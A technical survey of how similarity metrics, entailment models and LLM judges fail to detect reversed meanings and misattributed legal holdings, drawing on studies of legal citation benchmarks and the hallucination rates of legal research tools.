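The guard has trouble because, as Frias noticed, a reversal in ordinary writing tends to change only a word or two, while a restatement changes nearly all of them. In his texts, a natural reversal had a token Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original, compared with about 0.06 for a full faithful restatement.

Any test set written in the natural way contains the same pattern, which makes word overlap a confounder. Overlap varies with the property under test, so a score that responds only to overlap can seem to respond to that property. Frias removed this confounder with a two-by-two design. Each original gets four variants, which combine the same or opposite decision with close or distant wording. The variants below illustrate the design for the trial instruction, and the cosines are invented.

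| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | "Withhold the study drug from every participant who reports chest tightness" (0.98) | "Anyone complaining of a tight chest must not receive the trial medication" (0.80) |
| Opposite decision | "Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness" (0.95) | "Anyone complaining of a tight chest must receive the trial medication" (0.76) |

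A naive test set contains only the bottom-left and top-right cells, because people write those variants unprompted. The metric wrongly scores the reversal (0.95) above the faithful text (0.80). If a task has ten originals, each with one restatement and one reversal, and every reversal outscores every restatement, the metric gets all 100 comparisons wrong and its AUROC is 0.

Comparing the same scores within a column gives the opposite result. The faithful text scores higher at close wording (0.98 against 0.95) and at distant wording (0.80 against 0.76), for an AUROC of 1. Both tests use the same embedding model and differ only in which pairs they compare.

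Frias tested two tasks, judging whether two hypotheses are the same and whether a constraint survives a rewrite, with ten originals for each task and 80 pairs in total. The naive comparison, which uses half of the pairs, gave an AUROC of at most 0.040 in all 18 combinations of model and task, and exactly 0 in 13 of them. When the comparison used all four cells and held overlap constant, the same models scored between 0.440 and 0.815.

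Ten pairs under each label is a small sample, but luck is an unlikely explanation for the zeros. Because the pairs share their originals, a fair shuffle can only exchange the two labels within each original. That leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements, so the chance of a perfect separation in either direction is 2 in 1,024, or about 0.002. Shuffling the labels freely would give 2 in 184,756, but it would ignore the pairing.

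Frias compared reversals with restatements in 180 cases and found that the restatement moved the vector further every time, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. He treated this as a main result but later withdrew it, because the reversals had shared far more words with the originals than the restatements had. With word overlap held constant, the reversal moved the vector further in 29 of 36 comparisons.

### What the better models can do at matched overlap

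Embeddings can tell at least some sentences from their reversals, so the common claim that they can't is too strong. Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared about as many words with the original. On the hypothesis task, the embedding model bge reached an AUROC of 0.900 and mxbai reached 0.895. On the constraint task, they scored 0.790 and 0.820. This fits the geometric argument that a reversal changes only a small component of the vector, which a comparison can detect when differences in wording don't obscure it.

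The result depends heavily on the model. Only 8 of the 18 combinations were clearly above chance. The model in the audited drift guard scored 0.535 and 0.440 on the balanced test, so it would have failed even with a perfect cutoff. It used a vector shortened to 256 numbers, but the shortening was not the cause, because the full-length vector scored 0.490 and 0.550.

A fixed cutoff is unreliable even with a good model. In the illustration, a cutoff of 0.965 separates the two closely worded variants and one of 0.78 separates the two distant ones, but no single cutoff does both. In Frias's data, the best cutoff differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between close and distant wording, with a median of 0.264, and the program cannot detect which kind of pair it is comparing. He found that using one cutoff for all pairs lowered balanced accuracy by 0.05 to 0.15. Software that picks the most similar texts instead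 of using a cutoff has the same problem because it ranks by the same score, and it chose a wrong match 20% to 40% of the time.

The evidence is less reassuring for role swaps. Frias describes edits that weaken a duty, change a quantity, remove a constraint or flip a decision, but reports no results for edits that exchange two participants. The closest comparison is Deng's test on PAWS pairs with matched overlap, where the best embedding model reached only 0.70. Changes in word order are probably harder for these models to detect than a changed verb.

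### Repairs that failed on new text

Frias tested two repairs that a developer would naturally try, and wrote down his predictions and pass marks before running them. The first used mxbai, one of the two strongest models, as a replacement. The second based the decision on word overlap as well as cosine, using a small statistical model fitted on the two-by-two set. He also had an earlier result for an entailment model used in place of cosine. The two columns are the two sets of rewrites from the drift-guard test. A separate writing session, with no access to the earlier texts or the code, produced the held-out set.

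| Repair | In-sample set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger embedding model, same kind of check | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Decision based on cosine and word overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Entailment model (AUROC) | 0.831 | 0.533 |

In all three rows, 0.5 is chance level. Frias had predicted that the second repair would pass, and it looked good enough to ship on the in-sample set. It failed on the held-out set because the link between overlap and meaning wasn't stable. In the in-sample set, faithful rewrites had Jaccard scores of 0.11 to 0.50, well below the average of about 0.65 for altered ones, so low overlap was a useful sign of a faithful rewrite. In the held-out set, faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79. A correction for overlap learned from one author's rewriting habits doesn't carry over to another's.

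The entailment model's fall from 0.831 to 0.533 matters more because entailment is the usual recommendation. It doesn't contradict entailment's strong result in *LexFlip*, because the drift-guard sets required scorers to accept reworded clauses and *LexFlip* did not. With 30 altered and 10 faithful rewrites, 0.533 means that the model ordered about 160 of 300 pairs correctly. The model may have some skill, since the confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 0.71, but the interval excludes the in-sample score.

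All of this evidence comes from a small amount of text. The two-by-two set has ten pairs per cell, and one annotator labeled them. One language model wrote the pairs for a single project, mostly as short software and clinical instructions. Frias audited one working system. The naive test's zeros are hard to dismiss, and the cosine ranges in that system overlap too much for any cutoff to work well. But nine opened code sites are too few to show how often other systems fail in the same way.

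He advises developers to treat a cosine cutoff only as a check on wording. To check meaning, he suggests a model that reads both texts together, used only for the kinds of change it has been shown to catch. He did not test this suggestion.

### A cutoff with a guarantee

Another way to choose a cutoff is to start from the errors it has to catch. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) does this for hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question from documents retrieved by a search. Hallucinations here are answers that the documents don't support.

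The method is called split conformal prediction. It needs a calibration set of *n* answers already known to be false. A program gives each one a score for how well the source supports it and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a target of 95%, the cutoff is the score at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)\times 0.95 \rceil,$$

and the program flags every new answer that scores at or below it. Suppose a new false answer comes from the same population as the old ones. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ordering, so it falls at or below the cutoff with a probability of at least 95%. With the 629 false answers that Sinha used for one benchmark, the cutoff is the 599th score, and the probability is 599/630, or 95.1%.

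The guarantee covers only false answers. Correct answers can also score below the cutoff, and the share that do is the false positive rate. A score that doesn't separate correct answers from false ones can still meet the guarantee if the cutoff is high enough to flag every answer.

Sinha's support score averaged the cosine similarity between the answer and the closest source sentence, an entailment model's estimated probability that the source supports the answer, and the word overlap between the answer and the source. The table gives the false positive rates at the 95% target.

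| Benchmark | Where the false answers came from | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Sinha paired questions with answers from other documents | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Several models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 | 88% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 50% |

The RAGTruth figure is based on 65 correct answers and has a confidence interval of 77% to 95%. About 92% of the WikiBio texts contain hallucinations, so the 50% figure is a rough estimate from few correct texts.

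On HaluEval, all three signals had a false positive rate of 100% when used alone, even though the entailment model had an AUROC of 0.81. Both figures are possible because the model's scores for false answers fell into two groups. Many were near 0 and easy to catch, but others were near 1, as high as the scores for correct answers. Catching 95% of the false answers required a cutoff of about 0.999, and almost no correct answer scored higher than that.

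This result depends heavily on the 95% target. Correct answers had an average entailment score of 0.933, so at most 13% of them can have scored 0.5 or lower. The false answers averaged 0.415. If their scores really were close to either 0 or 1, a cutoff of 0.5 would have caught nearly 60% of them. That may well be too few for a safety check, but the score would still clearly separate many false answers from correct ones.

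### Whether a language-model judge did better

Sinha also gave 200 HaluEval items to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked whether each answer was faithful to its document. The model wrongly flagged 7% of the correct answers, with an interval of 3.4% to 13.7%. He concludes that reasoning can solve the task but embeddings can't capture the relevant signal.

The 7% and 100% figures aren't quite comparable, because the judge replies only "faithful" or "hallucination", so Sinha couldn't tune it to catch 95% of the errors. He reports an F1 of 0.91 for the judge, which means it caught about 89 of the false answers if the test set had 100 correct and 100 false ones, as the interval implies. He also reports that the embedding-based check flagged more than 90% of the correct answers at every detection target he tried, which would leave the judge far ahead on the same data. But that result is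 hard to reconcile with the entailment scores above, which imply far fewer false alarms at a looser cutoff, so the size of the judge's lead is uncertain.

HaluEval's errors are also a poor stand-in for natural ones, although Sinha calls them real hallucinations, in contrast to the answers he swapped between documents. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) explain in *HaluEval* that they instructed ChatGPT to write plausible false answers and then pick the more convincing of two attempts. For a question about the party of the man who opened a spa centre in 1972, the right answer is "Conservative" and the made-up one is "Labour Party". The benchmark also contains 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies that people checked for errors, but those answer general requests and have no source document to compare with. The difference between Sinha's 0% and 100% is therefore a difference between careless and careful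 fabrications.

*Chainpoll* (2023) reports that the false answers in HaluEval's question-answering part averaged 66 characters and the clean ones 14. About 90% of the clean answers were shorter than 25 characters, against 5% of the false ones. A program that flagged every answer of 25 characters or more would therefore catch about 95% of the false answers and wrongly flag about 10% of the clean ones, without looking at the source. If Sinha's sample came from that part of the benchmark, counting characters would have beaten all his semantic scores, and length may have helped the judge too. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers also tended to be longer in other data, where simple length statistics often performed as well as elaborate detectors.

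Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) make a similar case with word counts in *PARALLAX*. On HaluEval, simply comparing the wording of the false and reference answers gave an AUROC of 0.98. They also tested 22 detectors, most of which use a model's internal state, on RAGTruth, where models answered freely and experts marked the errors. All 22 scored between 0.43 and 0.57. RAGTruth is the better guide to natural errors, so Sinha's 88% there is the more informative of his results.

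Sinha reports the judge's score on HaluEval only. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared five detectors, including a language-model judge, on HaluEval and on benchmarks of naturally occurring errors. All five had an F1 above 0.8 on HaluEval and below 0.7 on the natural errors, where the judge often matched detectors trained on labeled examples. On one of the benchmarks, every detector's F1 fell by 0.09 to 0.23 when the source was longer than 5,000 characters, as most contracts and court opinions are.

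## Holdings attributed to the wrong authority

Many court opinions contain several versions of the same rule, which may come from the majority, a dissenting judge, the lawyers or the trial judge. A summary can copy a sentence from such an opinion word for word and still be wrong about whose view it was. The case exists, and the rule may even be good law in another state. Only the link between the rule and the court is false, so this is a relational error, like the reversed debt. The *LexFlip* edits changed what a clause required, whereas here the wording of the rule can stay the same.

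*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) treats legal support as a relation W(c, a, k) among a claim *c*, an authority *a* (such as a case or statute) and a legal context *k*, which includes the court, the date and the stage of the proceedings. The relation holds if the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is still current and has the legal status that the answer gives it. In an attribution error, the source is real but does not support the claim. In a status error, the answer presents a dissent, a trial ruling or a judge's passing remark as controlling law. The paper argues that common scores miss attribution errors because the source is real and on topic, and miss status errors because they don't account for a source's legal force.

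Their main example is a person who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. An answer might say yes and cite Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which is a real rule on the right topic and does give 30 days. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A program that compared the answer with the cited rule would probably pass it. Here the mistake only makes the person hurry, but the opposite mistake, giving 60 days in a dispute between private parties, could lose the appeal.

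Taranukhin and Shwartz tried out their scheme on 18 short answers they wrote themselves, so the pilot tests the labels but doesn't measure how often real systems make errors.

### When the majority and the dissent use the same words

Suppose a buyer sues over a leaking roof that the seller knew about. The seller wins at trial, and a divided appeal court affirms. The majority writes, "A seller has no duty to warn a buyer of known defects", and limits this rule to buyers who had a chance to inspect the house. A dissenting judge writes, "A seller has a duty to warn a buyer of known defects." Consider three possible summaries:

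- True copy: "The court held that a seller has no duty to warn a buyer of known defects."
- False copy: "The court held that a seller has a duty to warn a buyer of known defects."
- True paraphrase: "The court did not require sellers to disclose faults they knew about."

An opinion is far longer than a summary sentence, so a checker often compares the summary with each sentence of the source and keeps the best score, as Sinha's support score did with cosine similarity. For a claim *c* and source sentences *s*₁ to *s*ₙ,

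$$\mathrm{score}(c) = \max_{j}\ \mathrm{sim}(c, s_j).$$

The dissent's sentence is one of the *s*ⱼ, so a claim copied from the dissent scores at least as high as its similarity to that sentence. The table gives unigram F1 scores.

| Summary | Against the majority's sentence | Against the dissent's sentence | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| True copy | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| False copy | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
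| True paraphrase | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The two copies tie because each contains all 12 words of its own source sentence. Taking the best match ignores who wrote the matching sentence, which is the only fact that separates them. The true paraphrase shares only the word "to" with either judge's sentence. An embedding model would rate the paraphrase much higher than word overlap does, since "disclose faults" is close in meaning to "warn of defects", but would still give the two copies nearly equal scores.

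Dissenting judges also often phrase their view as a correction of the majority. If this judge had written "The court should have held that a seller has a duty to warn a buyer of known defects", the false copy would score 0.94 and the true copy 0.88.

The line that names a dissent's author, such as "Judge Reed, dissenting", appears at the top of the dissent, perhaps several pages before the matching sentence. Software that splits an opinion into short passages before embedding them will separate the sentence from that line, so the author's name is lost unless a developer attaches it to every passage. Embedding the whole opinion as one vector includes the line, but only as a few words among thousands.

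A developer could instead compare summaries with the majority opinion alone. The true copy then scores higher than the false one, 0.86 to 0.79, but the false copy still scores far above the true paraphrase. The majority opinion can also include the dissent's version, as an argument by the buyer that the majority rejects. A graph can explicitly link a court to its ruling, and a later section covers programs that check legal answers this way.

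### A brief that misdescribed two rulings

In *United States v. Farris*, decided on April 3, 2026, the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, put aside a defendant's appeal against his prison sentence to address his lawyer's conduct. The lawyer, Steven Howe, had admitted using AI to draft the briefs. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Tell Was the File Name of the Principal Brief* (2026), the judges first suspected this because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is the AI platform of Westlaw, a legal research service.

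The briefs contained three quotations that did not appear in the sources Howe cited. Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'* reports that they also misrepresented two of the Sixth Circuit's own rulings, from 2013 and 2022. The court removed Howe from the case and denied him payment for the appeal, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

A program that only checked whether the cited cases exist would have passed both rulings. A text search would have caught the false quotations, but to find the misrepresentations, someone had to compare the brief's description with what the court had decided. This was probably easier for the judges in *Farris* because they were reading about their own court's decisions.

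Nobody knows how common this kind of error is in court. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker of AI hallucinations in court that had reached 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026, but the total includes invented cases as well as misdescribed ones. It also mentions a federal court's October 2026 review of filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

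### PARCEL, a test built from real decisions

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, measured how well language models catch such errors. Their test set, PARCEL, contains 3,396 claims about decisions of the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. Each claim is an explanatory parenthetical, the short note that a lawyer puts after a citation to explain why the case matters. A true parenthetical for the invented decision would be "(holding that a seller has no duty to warn a buyer of known defects)".

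To make the claims realistic, Demir and Canbaz collected 85 briefs and had a language model extract more than 700 parentheticals from them. They dropped direct quotations and simple statements of fact, which left 180 examples. With these examples as a guide, a model wrote up to ten true claims about each of 85 decisions from 2024 and 2025, 849 in total. It then altered the true claims to produce twice as many "refuted" claims, which the decision contradicts, and 849 "not found" claims, which the decision neither supports nor contradicts. Its prompt included the full opinion and instructions to keep the judge's vocabulary, so a false claim should sound as much like the opinion as a true one.

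The table lists the seven ways of making a false claim, with examples from the invented decision. The last column gives the average accuracy of the seven language models Demir and Canbaz tested.

| Type | Change | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority swap (refuted) | Gives the majority's holding to the dissent, or the reverse | "dissent concluding that a seller has no duty to warn" | 0.86 |
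| Entity swap (refuted) | Replaces a name with another from the same opinion | The broker in place of the seller | 0.91 |
| Reversed outcome (refuted) | Inverts the result | "reversing judgment for the seller" | 0.96 |
| Changed condition (refuted) | Alters a limit on the rule | "whether or not the buyer could inspect the house" | 0.97 |
| Phantom citation (not found) | Adds a precedent that the opinion never cites | "following *Ames v. Dorr*" | 0.72 |
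| Unaddressed argument (not found) | Reports that the court declined to decide a point that never came up | "declining to reach the seller's waiver defense" | 0.80 |
| Missing detail (not found) | Adds a plausible fact | "dismissing a suit filed in March 2019" | 0.81 |

Each model received the whole decision and one claim, and answered "supported", "refuted" or "not found". Demir and Canbaz did not test embedding metrics, so PARCEL gives no direct measure of how well similarity scores would perform. It does show that authority swaps are harder than other contradictions, even for models that read both texts together. A model can detect a reversed outcome by finding one sentence that contradicts the claim. With an authority swap, the matching sentence agrees with the claim, so the model also has to work out which judge wrote it.

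Phantom citations had the lowest average, largely because one model, Llama 3.3 70B, got only 24% of them right. The other six averaged about 0.83 on phantom citations and 0.86 on authority swaps. (The seven listed scores for phantom citations average 0.74, so the published 0.72 may be slightly wrong.) Authority swaps were the hardest type for the most accurate model overall, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which scored 0.86 on them and at least 0.93 on everything else. Its overall accuracy of 97% is a little suspect because Demir and Canbaz also used it to help build the set.

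The most dangerous mistake is to accept a false claim as supported. Together, the seven models accepted 4.3% of refuted claims and 15.4% of not-found claims. Llama again accounts for much of the second figure, since it accepted 48.8% of not-found claims while the other six averaged about 10%. Demir and Canbaz do not break these rates down by type. About three quarters of the errors on refuted claims were acceptances, and the rest were "not found" answers. If authority swaps followed the same pattern, the models accepted roughly one in ten of them.

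Some of the accepted claims may not be errors. One not-found claim described an appeal from a conviction for leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The opinion names only the section of the Vehicle and Traffic Law that the defendant violated, and the claim restates that section in plain English. Demir and Canbaz count the answer "supported" as wrong because the words don't appear in the decision, and they attribute it to the models' background knowledge. A lawyer might well accept the claim. But relying on background knowledge is harmful when it leads a model to accept a generally true rule that the cited court never adopted.

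Demir and Canbaz suggest that having several models vote could reduce the risk, since all seven failed together on only eight claims. The gain would be small. At least four models failed on 4.65% of the claims and at least five on 2.21%, so a simple vote would be right on 95.3% to 97.8% of them, compared with 97% for Gemini alone.

### Checking citations without the opinion in hand

PARCEL supplies the right opinion, but someone checking a brief has to find it first. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested this harder task. They sorted the citation errors in real court filings into five types and built a set of 1,300 short texts containing such errors. One type, content misrepresentation, is citing a real case for something it does not support. In a May 2025 filing, a lawyer wrote that a Pennsylvania court had stressed in *Blackwell v. Eskin* that a person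 suing over an embarrassing statement must show its exact content and origin. Liu and colleagues found nothing in that decision about identifying the words in a complaint.

A thousand of the texts are excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could use chatbots to write them. Liu and colleagues planted errors in half of them. For the error type called content misrepresentation, a language model rewrote the brief's account of a holding to make it wrong. One original said that members of the US Parole Commission can face civil rights suits when they act under a particular act of Congress, and the altered version has them acting under the Eighth Amendment. The altered sentence still names a real case, real officials and a real legal source, but it connects them wrongly.

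The other 300 texts are holdings that language models attributed to real cases in an earlier study. Liu and colleagues checked each one against Westlaw and found 42 correct.

They then gave several language models tools for searching the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. The table shows the share of each type of error that three of the systems found. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran in the researchers' own agent program, while Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

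| Planted error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case that does not exist | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Case name that belongs to another citation | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Content misrepresentation | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |
| Wrong page number | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |

An agent can detect an invented case with a single lookup, but to detect a misrepresented one it has to open the opinion and read it. GPT-5 used 37% of its actions to search inside opinions it had already found, compared with 15% for the weak Qwen3-8B, which caught only 45.8% of the misrepresentations. Liu and colleagues call content misrepresentation the hardest type of error for every system, but in their figures five of the six systems missed a larger share of the wrong page numbers. Wrong page numbers are hard to catch because free copies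 of opinions often lack the official page numbers.

GPT-5's high detection rate came with many false alarms. Across all error types, only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained an error, compared with 76.1% for Claude Code. The agents did not label their flags by type, so the number of false alarms about holdings is unknown. Some false alarms came from gaps in the CourtListener database. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of the 132 genuine citations in the test texts that could not be found there.

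The 83.2% may also overstate GPT-5's ability. Of the 416 content misrepresentations in the full set, 258 are false holdings from the earlier study. Each is a statement followed by "See" and a citation, and 86% of the texts in that format are false, so a system could score well by flagging every text in that format without reading any opinions. The misrepresentations in the briefs are closer to what a clerk would face, but Liu and colleagues do not score them separately.

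### Legal agents that misapply real sources

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, studied how often legal AI agents make errors. These agents are language models that can search for statutes and cases and work in several steps. The paper's 27 error types include "citation–content misapplication", such as citing Article 1062 of China's Civil Code for joint marital debts when the article covers joint marital property. They also include "party confusion", a role swap such as reversing Party A and Party B or treating an agent as the principal.

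One study ran 18 combinations of model and agent program on 3,414 questions of Chinese law. A language-model judge checked the reasoning, tool use and answers for each type of error. Even the best combination made at least one error in 89.0% of its attempts. This isn't comparable to an ordinary error rate, because a single error of any type counts and the multiple-choice questions were ones that six other models had failed on every try. When the agents answered an objective question correctly, their reasoning still contained at least one legal error 68% of the time on average. These figures pool many types of error, so they don't measure the rate of misapplied citations alone.

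Zhou and colleagues measured which errors occur together using "lift", the rate at which two errors appear in the same attempt divided by the rate expected if they were independent. The highest lift between error types from different groups was 7.07, between errors about the rank of a legal source and errors that mix up the prevailing view and a minority view. An agent that makes the first kind of error is therefore much more likely than usual to make the second. Mistaking a dissent for a holding involves both, although the study covers only Chinese law, where precedent plays a smaller part than in New York.

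### Error rates of legal research tools

Legal research tools typically use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026) reports the newest measurements. It covers eight systems built by researchers, each combining one of two search methods with one of four language models. The 317 questions concerned the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and Luxembourg's civil code. Depending on the system and the law, between 8.3% and 48.3% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. Most of the faulty answers contained only one such claim.

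Error rates depended on the search method as well as the model. With a keyword search, GPT-5 made errors in 20.1% of answers on the GDPR and 8.3% on the civil code. With an embedding-based search, the rates rose to 36.2% and 22.0%. GPT-4, by contrast, did better with the embedding search on both laws.

Das and colleagues also report "strict" rates, which count only contradicted claims. These should never exceed the ordinary rates, but for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, the strict rate is 16.6%, twice the ordinary 8.3%. The two rates probably come from different comparisons, so the strict ones are hard to interpret.

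Some of the questions contained a wrong attribution. One asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems answered as if it did. Das and colleagues tested six of the systems on another 142 questions written by a legal expert. For the GDPR, all six made the most errors on questions with a false premise, with error rates from 11.5% to 53.9%.

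None of these systems is a commercial product, and the best-known figures for commercial tools are older. *Hallucination-Free* (2025), the first preregistered test of such tools, found that products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports 17% for Lexis+ AI and 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. In one error, described in LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*, Lexis+ AI presented a rule from *Arturo D.* as good law and cited the decision that overruled it. Both cases exist and discuss the rule, so a similarity check would probably have passed the answer.

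The tests behind those figures date from 2024 and do not cover CoCounsel, the tool in *Farris*. The range of 8.3% to 48.3% can't show whether the tools have improved since then, because Das and colleagues used different systems, questions and laws. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) similarly describes legal AI studies as snapshots of particular tools on particular tasks.

More recent evidence on a commercial tool suggests that wrong attribution persists. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) describes a survey of state laws in which Westlaw AI was asked whether employers may make voluntary contributions to reduce their rates. It wrongly answered yes 16 times. For Alabama and Florida, it cited real regulations that cover protesting and appealing a rate but do not authorize voluntary contributions. For Virginia, its answer stated that the statutes it had been given did not mention the relevant deadline,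 but still concluded that the law allowed the contributions, based on "general practice".

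## Entailment models as a replacement for similarity

An entailment model takes a premise and a hypothesis and estimates whether the hypothesis is true if the premise is. It therefore directly estimates whether a source supports a statement, which is what someone checking a contract summary or a case citation wants to know.

### Reading the two texts together

The program joins the premise and the hypothesis into one sequence, with a marker between them, and runs the whole sequence through the model. In each layer, the vector for any token can draw on every token in both texts. The vector for "buyer" in the generated sentence can therefore take account of the "buyer" in the source and of its position before "owes". At the end, the model has one vector **h** for the pair, which a small trained layer converts into three probabilities:

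$$(e, n, c) = \mathrm{softmax}(W\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad e + n + c = 1.$$

Here *e* is the probability of entailment, *c* of contradiction and *n* of neither (neutral). The softmax function turns any three numbers into positive ones that add up to 1.

The vector **h** only has to represent how the two texts relate, so a reversed role doesn't have to share space with the topic, as it does in a sentence embedding. This may be why models that read both sentences in one pass did much better than embedding models in Deng's experiment on PAWS.

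*Beyond Scale and Generation* (2026) found the same advantage in entity matching, which means deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. Models that encoded each record separately averaged an F1 of 72.5 with 0.6 billion parameters and 81.5 with 8 billion. Models that read the two records together reached 83.0 with 0.6 billion.

### Testing in both directions

Entailment has a direction, so a program can run the model twice, first with the source as the premise and then with the generated text as the premise. The table gives the correct answers for the debt sentences and two more variants, each paired with the source "The buyer owes the seller 40,000 dollars".

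| Generated sentence | Does the source entail it? | Does it entail the source? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: "The seller is owed 40,000 dollars by the buyer" | Yes | Yes | Same meaning |
| Swap: "The seller owes the buyer 40,000 dollars" | No | No | Invents one debt and omits the other |
| "The buyer owes the seller money" | Yes | No | Omits the amount |
| "The buyer owes the seller 40,000 dollars, due in June" | No | Yes | Invents a due date |

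Testing whether the source entails the output detects invented content, and testing whether the output entails the source detects omissions. *LexFlip* scored its edited statute clauses this way, with a multilingual entailment model, and got the margin fraction of 0.670. Similarity metrics can also miss omissions. When He and colleagues cut news summaries short, the F1 version of BERTScore and two versions of ROUGE did not score the shortened summaries lower.

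The omission test only makes sense when the two texts should contain the same information, as a translation or a plain-language contract should with its original. A summary leaves out most of its source on purpose, so it will never entail the whole source. A developer can instead test a summary for invented content against the source and for omissions against a reference summary.

### How MENLI turned entailment into a score

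In *MENLI*, Chen and Eger (2022) tested ready-made entailment models as a general metric for translations and summaries. They tried five formulas based on the probabilities of entailment (*e*), neutral (*n*) and contradiction (*c*): *e*, −*c*, *e* − *n*, *e* − *c* and *e* − *n* − 2*c*. They computed each formula from reference to candidate, from candidate to reference, and as the average of the two, which gave 15 possible metrics.

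For translation, the best general choice was *e* averaged over both directions. For summaries compared with a reference, it was *e* − *c* from candidate to reference, the direction that detects omissions. This makes sense because a good summary can include true facts that the reference leaves out. For summaries compared with the source, the best formula was −*c*, which penalizes only contradiction.

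Scoring by −*c*, the negated contradiction probability, is risky for role swaps because the reversed debt is strictly neutral, not a contradiction. Suppose a model gives the swap probabilities of 0.03 for entailment, 0.90 for neutral and 0.07 for contradiction, and gives the paraphrase 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. The entailment probability *e* scores them 0.03 and 0.95, but −*c* scores them −0.07 and −0.01 on a scale from −1 to 0, so the swap gets a nearly perfect score.

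Chen and Eger tested robustness with triplets much like the debt sentences. Each has a reference, a paraphrase, and a copy of the reference with one planted error, such as a wrong number, a wrong name or an added negation. A metric is right if it scores the paraphrase higher than the copy with the error, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. They also measured how well the metrics agreed with human ratings of ordinary translations and summaries. The table shows two entailment metrics, one built on the model RoBERTa and the other on DeBERTa.

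| Metric | Edited translations, accuracy | Ordinary translations, correlation | Edited summaries, accuracy | Ordinary summaries, correlation on consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 32.9% | 0.380 | 18.2% | 0.044 |
| BERTScore | 65.3% | 0.620 | 59.8% | 0.221 |
| Entailment, RoBERTa | 85.0% | 0.451 | 86.4% | 0.632 |
| Entailment, DeBERTa | 86.6% | 0.439 | 80.6% | 0.706 |

The entailment metrics were far better at rejecting planted errors, and they agreed better with people about whether a summary was factually consistent. They agreed less well with people about the quality of individual translations, and less well than BERTScore about whether a summary was coherent. Entailment models are not designed to measure style.

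Chen and Eger therefore mixed the two kinds of metric. After rescaling both to run from 0 to 1, they computed

$$C = w\,N + (1 - w)\,M,$$

where *N* is the entailment score, *M* is the other metric and *w* is the weight on entailment. With *w* = 0.2, BERTScore's correlation on ordinary translations rose by about 4%, to roughly 0.64, and its accuracy on edited ones rose by about 24%, to roughly 81%. For summaries, the best weight was 0.8, which improved existing metrics by 25% to 30% on both kinds of test.

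None of the errors planted in *MENLI* swaps two participants. Nine of the twelve edits change the information by adding, dropping or replacing words. Only one edit changes word order alone, and it shuffles the sentence at random. Chen and Eger count it as a fluency error, a category in which the entailment metrics mostly performed at chance. So *MENLI* is good evidence that entailment catches wrong numbers and names, but it doesn't show that entailment catches a swap of debtor and creditor.

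### The subject-object swap in HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had already tested that kind of reversal in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). They suspected that entailment models had learned the shortcut of answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 templates. The shortcut gives the wrong answer for half of the templates and the right answer for the rest.

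One template exchanges subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". Every noun in the vocabulary can plausibly do or undergo every action, so a model can't reject a swap because it sounds odd. For scoring, McCoy and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into "not entailed", so they didn't have to decide which of the two labels a swap deserves.

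They trained four models on MNLI, a standard collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs that crowd workers wrote and labeled. BERT, the best of them, got 84% of ordinary MNLI test pairs right and 0% of the swaps. The other three scored between 0% and 3% on the swaps.

Running such a model in both directions doesn't help, because the debt swap contains exactly the same words as the source. A model that relies on shared words finds entailment both ways and so rates the two sentences as perfectly equivalent. It may give a lower score to the true paraphrase, which adds "is", "owed" and "by". It would then rank the sentences just as word counting does.

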